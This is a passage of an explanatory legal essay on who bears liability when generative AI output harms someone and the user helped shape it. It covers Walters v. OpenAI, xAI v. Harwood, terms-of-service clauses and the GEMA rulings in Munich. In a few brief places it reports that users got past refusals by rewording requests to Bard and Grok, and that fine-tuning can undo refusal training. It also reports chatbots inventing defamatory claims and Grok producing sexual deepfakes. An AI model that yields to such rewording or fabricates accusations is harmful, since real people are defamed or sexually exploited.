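# Who is responsible for harmful AI output that the user partly authored

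## How a user can contribute to what a model produces

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or video in response to a person's input. Some of this output does harm. A chatbot may report that a real person committed a crime that never took place, or give a sick person dangerous advice, and an image model may turn a holiday photograph into a sexual one. Courts and legislatures must then decide who should compensate the injured person. The decision is harder because the output has more than one source. The American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* points out that it depends on the training data, the model's design and the user's prompt together. The user's share ranges from a one-line question to nearly every word of the result.

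Four parties recur in these disputes. The developer trains the model, and the host runs it and answers requests. One company often does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but some hosts train no models. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) gives the example of HuggingFace Chat, which served only models that other people had made. The user gives the input and receives the output. The victim is whoever the output injures, which may be the user or someone who has never used the service. A business that builds an app on another company's model is a user of that company's service and something close to a host for its own customers.

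### From input to output

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Unless users alter the model itself, they can affect the result only by changing the tokens already in the sequence or how the software picks the next one.

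Henderson and colleagues explain that models tend to repeat themselves if the software always picks the most likely token. The software therefore usually draws tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities, so the same question can get a true answer one time and a false one the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If "theft" scores one point more than "fraud", it is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at a temperature of 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. Another setting, top_p, limits the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen share, such as 90 per cent.

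The probabilities come from training. The developer first trains the model on more text than anyone could check item by item, much of it from the web. Most developers then train it further on answers that paid contractors write or rate. The first stage teaches the model to produce plausible continuations, and a plausible continuation of a question about someone's misdeeds is an account of misdeeds. That is how ChatGPT 3.5 came to state that Mark Lemley, a law professor, had lost a case over stolen trade secrets. There was no such case. Henderson and colleagues, including Lemley, suspect that the model had learned to associate him with trade secrets because he writes about them. GPT-4 did not make the same mistake.

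The host also shapes the result, usually by putting standing instructions before the user's message. A service that searches the web adds passages from the pages it finds. The model receives all of this as one sequence, so a false sentence in the answer may come from the user, a web page or no identifiable source. Filters may also affect the output. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, separate classifiers check the request and then the answer as it is generated, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

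One common kind of image model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and the prompt steers each step towards what the words describe. When the user supplies a photograph, the software can start from a copy with noise added, or redraw only one region and keep the rest. If the photograph shows a person, the user has supplied the face in the resulting picture, while much of what the person appears to be doing comes from the model.

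### Where the user comes in

The user's most obvious contribution is the request, which sets the subject and often the form of the output. A request can also contain assumptions. For example, a question about why somebody went to prison assumes that they did. A user can also supply facts, documents or examples for the model to work from. Henderson and colleagues note that a model may reuse what a user puts in the prompt, and that it then behaves more like a platform copying its users' material. Users can do all of this in an ordinary message, so a host that accepts messages can hardly rule it out, though it can filter them. Users can contribute pictures only if the host builds a feature for it. OpenAI offers image editing as a service and, according to its *Changelog*, added editing guided by markup in November 2026.

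A user contributes more directly by supplying some of the answer's wording. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for programmers, shows this with a harmless question about Claude's favourite colour. The programmer writes the opening of the answer, up to the words "it would be green because", and the model continues as if it had written the opening itself. Anthropic dropped the feature with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Fable 5 also rejects such requests. A host cannot easily remove the cruder version, in which the user pastes a sentence into a message and asks the model to repeat it or write what follows.

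Hosts have also been removing the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature or top_p on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI accepts no custom values for either on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The customer supplies example inputs with the desired outputs, and further training adjusts the model's weights so that it is more likely to produce similar outputs. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced that customers could make custom versions of what was then a leading model. OpenAI is now withdrawing the service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, the service has also been closed to organisations that had not used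 a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new training, although existing custom models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Google still sells fine-tuning of its Gemini models, and Amazon's cloud offers it for Claude, according to the software company Tessl.

Users who have a model's weights can run it on their own computer, where they can write the opening of the answer, set the temperature, fine-tune the model on whatever they like and edit the weights directly, without anyone's permission or a host's filter. The developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but more training can undo that. Henderson and colleagues describe a researcher who fine-tuned a model on hateful posts from the message board 4chan and then set it to post there automatically. The developer also cannot recall the weights.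 According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, such models "cannot be contained" once released.

### A ladder of five rungs

These contributions can be ranked by how much the user adds, from least to most. In an invented example, Marta Olsen runs a café and has never stolen anything or been accused of stealing. At every level, the output contains the same false claim that she stole $4,000 from a former employer, and only the user's part in it changes.

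1. An open question. The user asks who Marta Olsen, the café owner, is. The answer includes the theft. The user supplied a name and an occupation, and the accusation came from the model.
2. A leading request. The user asks what Olsen stole from her former employer. The question takes a theft for granted. The model supplies the sum, a date and perhaps a newspaper article that does not exist.
3. Supplied material to rewrite. The user pastes in rough notes, which say that Olsen took $4,000 from the till at her old job, and asks for a news report. The accusation is the user's. The professional tone is the model's, and so is any detail that the notes lack. With an image model, the user might upload Olsen's photograph and ask for a picture of her emptying the till.
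4. Supplied wording to continue or repeat. The user types "Marta Olsen stole $4,000 from her former employer" and has the model set the sentence as the text of a poster, or carry on from it.
5. An altered model. The user fine-tunes an open-weight model on invented articles about Olsen the thief. From then on an innocent question about her brings out the accusation, whoever asks it.

The biggest step on the ladder is from the leading request to the supplied notes, because there the full accusation starts to come from the user. In real cases this step will be less clear. If the notes say only that money went missing while Olsen worked at the shop, and the finished report calls her the thief, the user supplied the material but the model added the damaging part. Supplied wording raises the same problem, because the model may only repeat the user's sentence, or it may continue it and add an arrest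 and a confession. Anyone placing a case on the ladder has to compare the input with the output line by line, not just check which feature of the service the user had switched on.

The cases also differ in who reads the accusation first. Defamation, the legal wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement, requires that the statement reach a person other than its subject. Henderson and colleagues argue that an answer to the user already meets that condition, and a user who passes the answer on communicates it again. When the user asks an open question, they may be the first person the claim deceives. The user who typed the poster's sentence learns nothing when the model repeats it, and the harm to Olsen starts when the poster goes up. The case of the altered model may involve two users, the one who changed the weights and a stranger who later asks about a café without knowing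 that the model was altered.

Henderson and colleagues present an earlier and shorter ladder of four prompts about a man named Brian Lee. The first two are "What can you tell me about Brian Lee?" and "What crimes has Brian Lee committed?". If the model answers with an invented robbery, they see a false factual assertion by the system in the first case and probably in the second. The third prompt asks for facts to support the argument that Lee committed a robbery on a particular night. They find this one ambiguous, since the user may believe the story or may want one made up. The fourth asks for a story about a robbery by a person of that name. The model then writes fiction at the user's request, and if the user forwards it as fact, the user is the one lying. All four prompts would sit on the two lowest rungs of the Olsen ladder, because none gives the model a text to work on or changes its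 weights. They show that the user's knowledge matters as well as the user's input, since a person who asks for a story knows that it is fiction.

Changing the temperature doesn't count as a level of user contribution. Raising it makes unlikely words more common and so can make a false answer more likely, but it doesn't supply an accusation. Getting round safeguards isn't a separate level either, because it can happen at any level. In 2023 Google's Bard declined to answer a question about accusations against Peter Henderson. Henderson and colleagues report that after a small change of wording, it produced detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct with invented quotations. The user had worked around a refusal, which may well count as fault, but the content of the allegations still came from the model.

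All of this assumes that somebody can find out what the user typed. A company that hosts a model can often show this. Anthropic, for instance, requires 30 days of data retention for use of Fable 5. When a model runs on a private computer, the developer has no such record. Misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace and prevent, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by the research institute IISD.

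### Legal terms, and whose injury it is

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. Defamation and negligence are both torts. Negligence means injuring someone by failing to take the reasonable care one owes them. To prove causation, the victim has to show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the two are connected closely enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for injuries from a defective product even if nobody was careless. Immunity stops a claim that might otherwise succeed. The relevant immunity here is Section 230, the American statute that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Lawyers disagree on whether it covers a model's answers.

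How these rules apply to the user depends on who was harmed. In some cases it was the user. A mother in Florida sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son took his own life following long exchanges with one of them. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) recounts that in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the mother's product liability and negligence claims go forward. The judge decided only that the complaint stated a proper claim, not that the facts in it were true. Still, the ruling was a departure, since two years earlier Henderson and colleagues had written that courts had not applied product liability to pure speech. *Raine v. OpenAI*, in California, also concerns a suicide. Cases of bad advice belong in the same group. The user contributes least when asking an open question, as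 in 2021, when a ten-year-old asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge and the device suggested a stunt with a coin and a live plug.

When a user is harmed by output they helped produce, the company can argue that the user's own behaviour contributed to the harm, for example by ignoring a warning or continuing to press after the service had refused. A court that accepts the argument may reduce the compensation, and under some rules may deny it altogether.

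Olsen typed nothing, and neither did the woman in a sexual deepfake or the pensioner who loses his savings to a letter that a swindler wrote with a chatbot. Rinkerman describes disputes over a mass shooting at a university and over a double murder, in which a chatbot allegedly helped the killer. In such cases the user is a second wrongdoer, whom the victim may sue along with the company or instead of it, and the user's conduct is no reason to call the victim careless. The company's best argument is then that the user's act was independent enough to break the chain of causation. Henderson and colleagues think this argument gets stronger the more the user has done, through elaborate prompting or fine-tuning, but that a negligence claim could survive even then if reasonable precautions would have stopped the user.

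The user and the person harmed can be the same. If Olsen asks a chatbot about herself and reads that she is a thief, she has no defamation claim until somebody else sees the statement. When the victim is someone else, the user may still have done nothing wrong. For example, if a customer asks an honest question about the café and keeps the answer to himself, Olsen can sue only the company. Because she is a private citizen, she would have to show at least that the company should have known the statement was false. Henderson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether knowing in general that a chatbot invents things is enough. If it is not, and the customer repeats the story in good faith, Olsen may have no claim against anyone.

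## The view that the user is the author and the model a tool

People who take this view compare a generative model to a word processor or a camera. They hold that the user makes the output and should be responsible if it harms someone. AI companies argue this in court and write it into their terms of service. The White House has asked Congress to protect developers on similar grounds.

### Why blame the user

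The user who made the poster saying Marta Olsen stole $4,000 decided to accuse her, typed the accusation, saw the finished poster and taped it to a lamp post. The model did the lettering. If the user had written the poster with a felt-tip pen, nobody would think of suing the pen's maker. The user was also in a better position than anyone at the AI company to know that the accusation was false, and was the last person who could have kept it private.

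The user usually knows things about the request that the host can't see. Someone who pastes in notes about a theft and asks for a news report may be a reporter with court papers, a novelist, or a former colleague with a grudge, and all three could type the same words. If the host had to pay whenever the notes turned out to be false, it would have to investigate its users or refuse them all, and the reporter and the novelist would lose a useful service because of the colleague.

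OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) relied on an expert witness, Jules White, who considered it technically infeasible for a developer to monitor the factual accuracy of answers that a model writes in near real time. Hosts have since become better at screening output, but a filter can recognise a sexual image much more easily than it can check whether a café owner once robbed a till.

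Supporters of this view also argue on moral grounds that a person who sets out to humiliate someone has made a choice, and that a rule holding the toolmaker responsible lets that person off lightly. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, wrote in January 2026 that people who make illegal content with it would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". OpenAI pleaded misuse by the user in its answer to *Raine*, the California suicide case. Outside the companies, Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do.

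These arguments are strongest when the user chose the harmful content. A customer who asks "Who is Marta Olsen?" has chosen only the subject. To hold that customer responsible for the accusation, one must argue that anyone who consults a machine known to make mistakes takes on the job of checking its answers. OpenAI argued roughly that in the first major American defamation case about a chatbot.

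### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. In June 2023 he sued OpenAI in a Georgia court over text that ChatGPT had produced for his friend Frederick Riehl. Riehl edited a gun-rights website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, which had just sued the attorney general of Washington state.

On 3 May 2023 Riehl pasted parts of the foundation's legal complaint into ChatGPT, asked for a summary, and got an accurate one. He then opened a new chat, gave only a web link to the complaint, and asked for a list of the accusations against the defendant. His version of ChatGPT had no internet access, and the first reply was that it could not read the document. Riehl entered the link again, and the model produced a summary of a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When he tried once more, the output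 named the defendant as Mark Walters. Riehl then asked for the paragraph about Walters, and the model supplied one.

None of it was true. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzling anything. The case number in the output belonged to an unrelated case. Riehl looked for news reports, found none, and called the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up. Riehl never published it. The next day he and Walters tried the same prompts but could not get the same result.

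In one of Riehl's two chats, he supplied the text and the model followed it. In the other, he supplied only a link, which the model could not open, and it invented both the crime and the culprit. Riehl may have been foolish to persist, but the accusation didn't come from him, so this chat belongs near the bottom of the ladder of user contributions.

OpenAI nevertheless tried to place responsibility on him. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023) called him a journalist who had "misused the software tool intentionally" and had forced an answer out of it. OpenAI also argued that there had been no "publication", the legal term for communicating a defamatory statement to a third person. Under its terms, ChatGPT helps users draft content, users own what they generate, and a human must take "ultimate responsibility" for anything published. On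 this argument, a company that gives a writer his own draft has not communicated anything to a third party. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024), the company called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool". OpenAI cited a 2020 federal appeals court decision, *Murray v. ILG Technologies*, for the rule that software tools do not publish to their users.

The argument wrongly infers authorship from ownership. A contract can settle who may reproduce or sell a text, but it can't change where the information came from. Someone who pays a researcher for a report may own it and still learn only by reading it that a neighbour is supposedly a thief. Riehl likewise first read the story about Walters on his screen.

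In January 2024 the Superior Court of Gwinnett County let the case go ahead. Its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024) gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judge rejected the drafting-tool argument or only thought it too early to end the case. Ten months later OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial when the essential facts are not in dispute. The user's ownership of the output was not among its three grounds.

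Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her order at length. Her grounds were these:

- **No defamatory meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it. OpenAI had warned him repeatedly about errors, the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data, and he had seen the system produce "flat-out fictional responses" before. He also did not in fact believe the story.
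- **No fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. As a public figure he also had to show actual malice, meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He could not.
- **No damages.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no harm. He had not asked for a retraction either, which ruled out punitive damages.

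Tedone (2026) points out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that any one of these grounds would have been enough. Only the first depends on the user, Riehl, and the judge treated him as a reader. She asked what he had been told and what he believed, and did not find that he had written the accusation or owned it. Half of the first ground would not have applied if the same output had reached a stranger who believed it.

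The other half might have survived, because every user of ChatGPT gets the warnings. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits like this one will fail. That would help the companies a great deal, even when the user had contributed nothing except a name. On fault, Walters argued that releasing a model known to invent things was negligent in itself. Cason answered that such a rule would amount to strict liability, since no amount of care could satisfy it. A careful company can also use that reasoning whatever the user typed.

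So the leading American victory for an AI company supports the tool view less than the result suggests. It is also one state trial court's decision under Georgia law, on unusually weak facts, and other courts are free to disagree.

### xAI v. Harwood

The facts xAI alleges in its own test case fit the view much better. On 14 July 2026 the company sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old South Carolina man, in a federal court in Texas. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) describes it as apparently the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. Microsoft had sued a group in 2024 over abusive images, but it accused that group of stealing access keys and breaking into its service, and nobody accuses Harwood of hacking Grok.

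According to xAI, Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and used Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones without the subjects' knowledge. The company also alleges that he made sexual abuse images of children, and that when Grok refused some of his requests, he kept rewording them to get past the refusals. Harwood faces separate criminal charges and had not publicly responded to the civil suit when The Next Web reported on it.

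If the allegations are true, Harwood chose the aim, supplied the photographs, knew that nobody had consented and worked around a refusal. In its complaint, quoted in Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026), xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". That description is hard to reconcile with the company's account of the refusals, because xAI had decided which pictures Grok should refuse to make. By the same account, a persistent amateur could get those pictures by rephrasing the request. A jury might take that as proof of Harwood's determination, of weak safeguards, or of both.

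xAI's own conduct further complicates the view that the user is the author. In August 2025 the company released a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images and video. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the turn of the year, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. In response, xAI cites its own figures for 2026: 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material, and at least 244 arrests.

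xAI wants damages and a permanent ban on Harwood's use of the service. It also wants him to indemnify it, that is, to cover what it may have to pay other people because of what he did. Its terms of service contain a promise by the user to bear "any and all claims" arising from the user's content or outputs, including legal fees. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) is scathing about this, even though Masnick, its author, agrees in principle that users should be liable. He objects that the complaint leaves out the company's part in building and promoting the feature. No ruling on xAI's claim appears in later press coverage.

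Tech Brew's suggestion that a win for xAI could set a precedent making users responsible for how they use an AI product's features seems too broad, because the claim is for breach of contract. A win would establish that Harwood broke his promises to xAI and owes it money, but xAI could still owe money to the people in the pictures. An indemnity is most useful to a company that may have to pay such people. If the user can't pay the company back, the company bears the loss.

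### What the terms of service can and cannot do

Clauses like xAI's are normal. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. They used the versions available in the European Union on 6 November 2025, 21 documents in all. Two annotators answered 59 questions about each service's terms, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled their disagreements.

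All six services made the user liable for outputs as well as inputs, particularly where a third party complains. None accepted liability for outputs, promised accuracy, or explained how a user could control what the model produces. All six gave users rights over the output, but five forbade using it to train another model, which is an odd restriction if the output is the user's own work.

Pandit and colleagues think this puts consumers in an impossible position. The user sees neither the training data nor the host's standing instructions, and can do little about a bad answer except reword the prompt. The researchers argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, which restricts contract terms that create a significant imbalance against the consumer. The study shows that the large services have all written the tool view into their contracts, so a consumer who dislikes it can hardly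 avoid it by switching services. It doesn't show whether courts will enforce the clauses.

But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. If the customer who asks about Marta Olsen has promised OpenAI that he will take responsibility for all output, Olsen has not given up any right to sue OpenAI. Car rental works the same way. A driver may agree to pay for any accident, but a pedestrian hit because the car had bad brakes can still sue the rental company. The company can then try to recover the money from the driver.

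A class action against xAI in San José includes such an outsider. *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (KQED, 2026) reports that four people are suing over sexualised images that they say Grok made of them. Three had accounts on X, the social network that carries Grok. The fourth is not alleged to have had an account, so she had no contract for the company to invoke. She says that a relative used Grok to alter childhood pictures of her.

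Victims who have accounts are in a weaker position. xAI argued that the other three had accepted X's terms, partly by clicking a "Got it" button, and so had to sue in Texas. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused to move or pause the case on 28 September 2026. xAI had more success against Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, who sued it in New York over images of herself. She conceded that she had seen the terms, and a judge there enforced the clause requiring her to sue in Texas. xAI has also sued her for breaking the terms by going to court in New York, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports. These disputes are about where a victim may sue, but they show how a company can use a contract against an injured person who is also a customer.

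A user may turn out not to have agreed to the terms of use. On 13 August 2026, in *Skaggs v. X.AI*, Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to send a privacy lawsuit to Texas because xAI had not given Grok's users proper notice of its terms. According to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026), the sign-up page had a line of grey text at the bottom, well below the buttons, with the links in white. The chat page had a similar line far below the text box. The judge accepted that Austin Skaggs had used Grok repeatedly and should have expected some terms, but found that this did not make up for hiding them.

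The ruling was about a clause on where to sue, but its reasoning also applies to the promise to indemnify xAI. That promise is part of the same terms, so a user who never accepted them never made it. The ruling won't help every user. Freeman distinguished five earlier cases in which courts had enforced xAI's or X's terms, some because the plaintiffs admitted having seen them. She also applied California contract law, whereas Harwood's case is in Texas. And xAI can solve the problem for new users by adding a checkbox; Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, calls the necessary fixes "trivially easy to implement".

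### When one party pays for another's wrong

Companies have a stronger defence in two Supreme Court decisions on secondary liability, or liability for helping someone else do wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They relied on a federal statute that lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets certain acts of terrorism. They argued that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to stop it.

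The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in wrongdoing, and the platforms had offered the terrorists only what they offered everyone else. Their recommendation software matched material to users regardless of its content. The justices compared the platforms to mobile phone and email providers, and did not think that failing to remove known bad users amounted to helping with the attack.

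*Cox v. Sony* applied similar thinking to copyright. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because its customers shared pirated music and Cox kept many of them connected after repeated complaints. A jury awarded a billion dollars, but in March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the remaining finding of liability. The majority held that a provider must intend its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing customers will infringe is not enough. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or supplied a service tailored to it. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but objected that the majority had unnecessarily closed off other routes to secondary liability.

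The benefit for AI companies is clear enough when the user commits the wrong and the company only supplied a general service. For example, a swindler might have a chatbot polish a fraudulent letter. The chatbot writes letters for everybody, and its maker knows only in a general way that some customers are crooks. The benefit is less clear for an app sold for undressing people in photographs, because the app looks tailored to abuse. Grok lies somewhere between the two. A plaintiff trying to prove that xAI encouraged abuse would point to Spicy Mode and to Musk, who had Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect". xAI could answer that he was joking about himself and that its terms forbid making such images of others.

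Both decisions give companies less protection than they might like. The Court interpreted federal law on terrorism and copyright. Defamation and negligence are mostly state law, so state courts may borrow the reasoning but don't have to. More importantly, Twitter had not made the Islamic State's videos and Cox had not recorded the songs. When ChatGPT composes an accusation or Grok draws a naked body, the victim can claim that the company itself did something wrong, and rules about helping others don't cover that claim. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for song lyrics in ChatGPT's output. An Amsterdam court imposed daily fines over Grok's images in March 2026, as PPC Land notes. A claim that the company designed its safeguards carelessly is also about the company's own conduct.

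The decisions are also no help when the user asked an honest question, because the user did nothing wrong that the company could have helped with.

Companies can try to close this gap by arguing that the user performs the act of generation, and copyright law offers a helpful precedent. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court held that cable customers who pressed a button to record a television programme made the copy themselves, even though the cable company owned and ran the servers that recorded it. A person who types a prompt also presses a button on someone else's machine. But the cable customer got exactly the programme they picked, whereas Riehl asked for a summary of a real lawsuit and got a fictional one. The comparison works well for a user who has the model repeat a sentence, but it gets weaker the more the model adds.

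### The White House proposal

Congress could settle some of this by statute. In March 2026 the White House published a national framework for AI, which recommends that Congress bar states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The argument for this is the same as for the tool view, with the added worry that each of the fifty states could penalise the same misuse differently.

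"Penalise" plainly covers fines, but it is unclear whether it covers an order to compensate a victim. The protection also depends on unlawful conduct by someone else, so it would not apply to a false answer to an honest question. The framework would let states keep enforcing their general laws, including those on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, against both developers and users. A state could therefore often bring the same case under one of those laws.

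The recommendation has no legal force unless Congress enacts it, and states have continued to act. A Minnesota ban on AI "nudification", the use of software to make a clothed person appear naked, took effect on 1 August 2026. xAI sued to block it. Depending on how one reads the White House's language, such a law punishes a company either for what its customers do or for supplying the tool they use. On 4 September a federal court refused for the second time to suspend the ban (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026), so the state can enforce it while xAI's lawsuit continues.

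## The view that the company answers for what its system writes

A customer asks a chatbot "Who is Marta Olsen, the café owner?" and gets a two-hundred-word answer that accuses Olsen of theft. The customer wrote no part of the accusation. People who want the company to answer for its system's output start from cases like this one. The company chose the training data, trained the model, wrote its standing instructions and decided which filters to run, and it earns the subscription fee. It can also change the model for every user.

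Supporters add that if courts don't hold the company liable, Olsen may have nobody to sue, because the customer asked in good faith and the websites in the training data may never have mentioned a theft.

### Speech or product

Lawyers make the case for company responsibility in two ways, which lead to different lawsuits. The first argument is that the output is the company's own speech. On this view, the company told the customer that Olsen is a thief and should answer for it as a newspaper would. Copyright claims over output are similar, since the owner of a song alleges that the company itself copied it. The second argument is that the model is a product and the harmful answer results from bad design. Olsen would then complain that the company sold a product that produces false accusations against real people when it could have sold a safer one.

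Someone who sues over speech has to identify a particular statement and show that it came from the company, so it matters directly how much of the wording the user supplied. In a product liability suit, the plaintiff has to prove a defect, and the user's input matters mainly because the maker may not have been required to foresee it.

In American law, a company can invoke the First Amendment if its system's output counts as speech, while a victim who sues over the output as a product has to overcome the courts' reluctance to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had identified with an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book.

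### GEMA v. OpenAI

The most thorough ruling that holds a company responsible for its system's output concerns song lyrics. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The Munich Regional Court I ruled mostly for GEMA on 11 November 2025.

GEMA's own lawyers entered the prompts, according to the published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). They asked ChatGPT what the lyrics of a song were, who wrote them and how the chorus went, and then asked for the first and second verses. They used GPT-4 and custom assistants built on GPT-4o, with web search switched off, so the words had to come from the model. The answers were often partly wrong. For "36 Grad",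 the model gave the chorus word for word and then made up a verse. The court held that the 25-word chorus was enough for infringement, as were four lines of "Männer" totalling 15 words.

OpenAI argued that the user alone made any copy, because the prompt starts the process and largely determines the content of the answer. In this view, the user directs a creative process and the software is an aid. OpenAI also accused GEMA of provoking the answers. GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts several times, and had told the custom assistants that they were experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full.

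The judges rejected this argument under both rights that GEMA relied on. The first was the right to make a work available to the public. OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, prepared the data and run the training, which led the models to memorise the songs. It was also responsible for the models' architecture. The prompts were simple and "specified no content", so the court would not attribute the infringement to the person who typed them. OpenAI had asked for the more lenient rules that German courts apply to search engines and platforms, but the court held that those rules are for companies that help others to infringe, and that OpenAI had infringed directly.

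The second was the right to copy. To decide who made a copy, German courts borrow a test from criminal law and ask who had *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act. The judges found that OpenAI had it, since its models had generated the specific content of the answers. Entering a prompt that triggered a copy did not make the user the copier. German law does treat the user of an internet radio recorder as the maker of the recording, much as *Cartoon Network* did for cable customers in America. The judges distinguished those recorders, noting that OpenAI's models are not recording devices. A recorder captures a broadcast that the user picked and somebody else transmitted.

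The court ordered OpenAI to stop using the lyrics, to disclose how much it had used them and what it had earned, and to pay damages yet to be set. It dismissed GEMA's separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by crediting them with garbled versions of their songs.

OpenAI appealed. Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described it as under appeal on 19 August 2026. Until that court rules, the judgment is the opinion of one trial court. The judgment also concerns memorised text, so the case for holding the company responsible is stronger than it would be in a defamation case. Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data, whereas the company could not have excluded a false accusation of theft that its model made up.

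### When the user provokes the output

LG München I limited its ruling by accepting that a company could lose control over the act to the user "if outputs are provoked by the user". The judges did not define provocation because they thought GEMA's questions fell far short of it.

Under this test, the company is clearly responsible for the answer to the open question about Olsen, and probably for the answer to the leading request. GEMA's lawyers had named the exact song they wanted, and the court still called their prompts open, so choosing the target is different from supplying the content. A user who types the accusation and has the model set it as a poster has supplied the content, so the company has a good argument that control has passed to the user. That argument is stronger if the user has altered the model. The court held OpenAI responsible because OpenAI had chosen the training data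 and run the training, but a company does neither when a user fine-tunes its model on invented articles.

Cases in which the user supplies material fall in between, and the same chamber ruled on one on 31 July 2026. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose software generates songs on request, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". This time GEMA's people prompted the software with the original lyrics, the title and a general style such as "70s, Disco". They entered the same prompt between 4 and 176 times per song and, by GEMA's account, picked the result that showed the infringement most strikingly. According to the law firm CMS, Suno objected that the outputs rested mainly on GEMA's prompts.

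Suno still lost. GEMA was suing over the music, and its prompts contained no melody, harmony or rhythm, so LG München I (2026) called even these prompts simple and open-ended. The court didn't treat the repetition as provocation either, because the prompts never changed, unlike a series of inputs altered to steer the result. It gave this reasoning in a part of the judgment about American law, but the reasoning carries over easily to the German test.

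This makes the Munich test more useful than the word "provoke" suggests. The court identified the damaging part of the output and asked who had supplied it. By that standard, the company is responsible if the user's notes record only that money went missing and the model names Olsen as the thief. The court's contrast with altered inputs would help companies against users like Terry Harwood. According to xAI, he kept rewording his requests until Grok stopped refusing them, which is close to what the court had in mind.

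Suno is considering an appeal, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*. One weakness of both cases is that the claimant produced the evidence. The outputs prove what the systems could do, but 176 attempts at one song are poor evidence of how often ordinary customers get the same result. The court conceded this when it said that, given the number of attempts, it could not assume that one prompt always leads to an identical infringement.

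### Who makes the copy in American law

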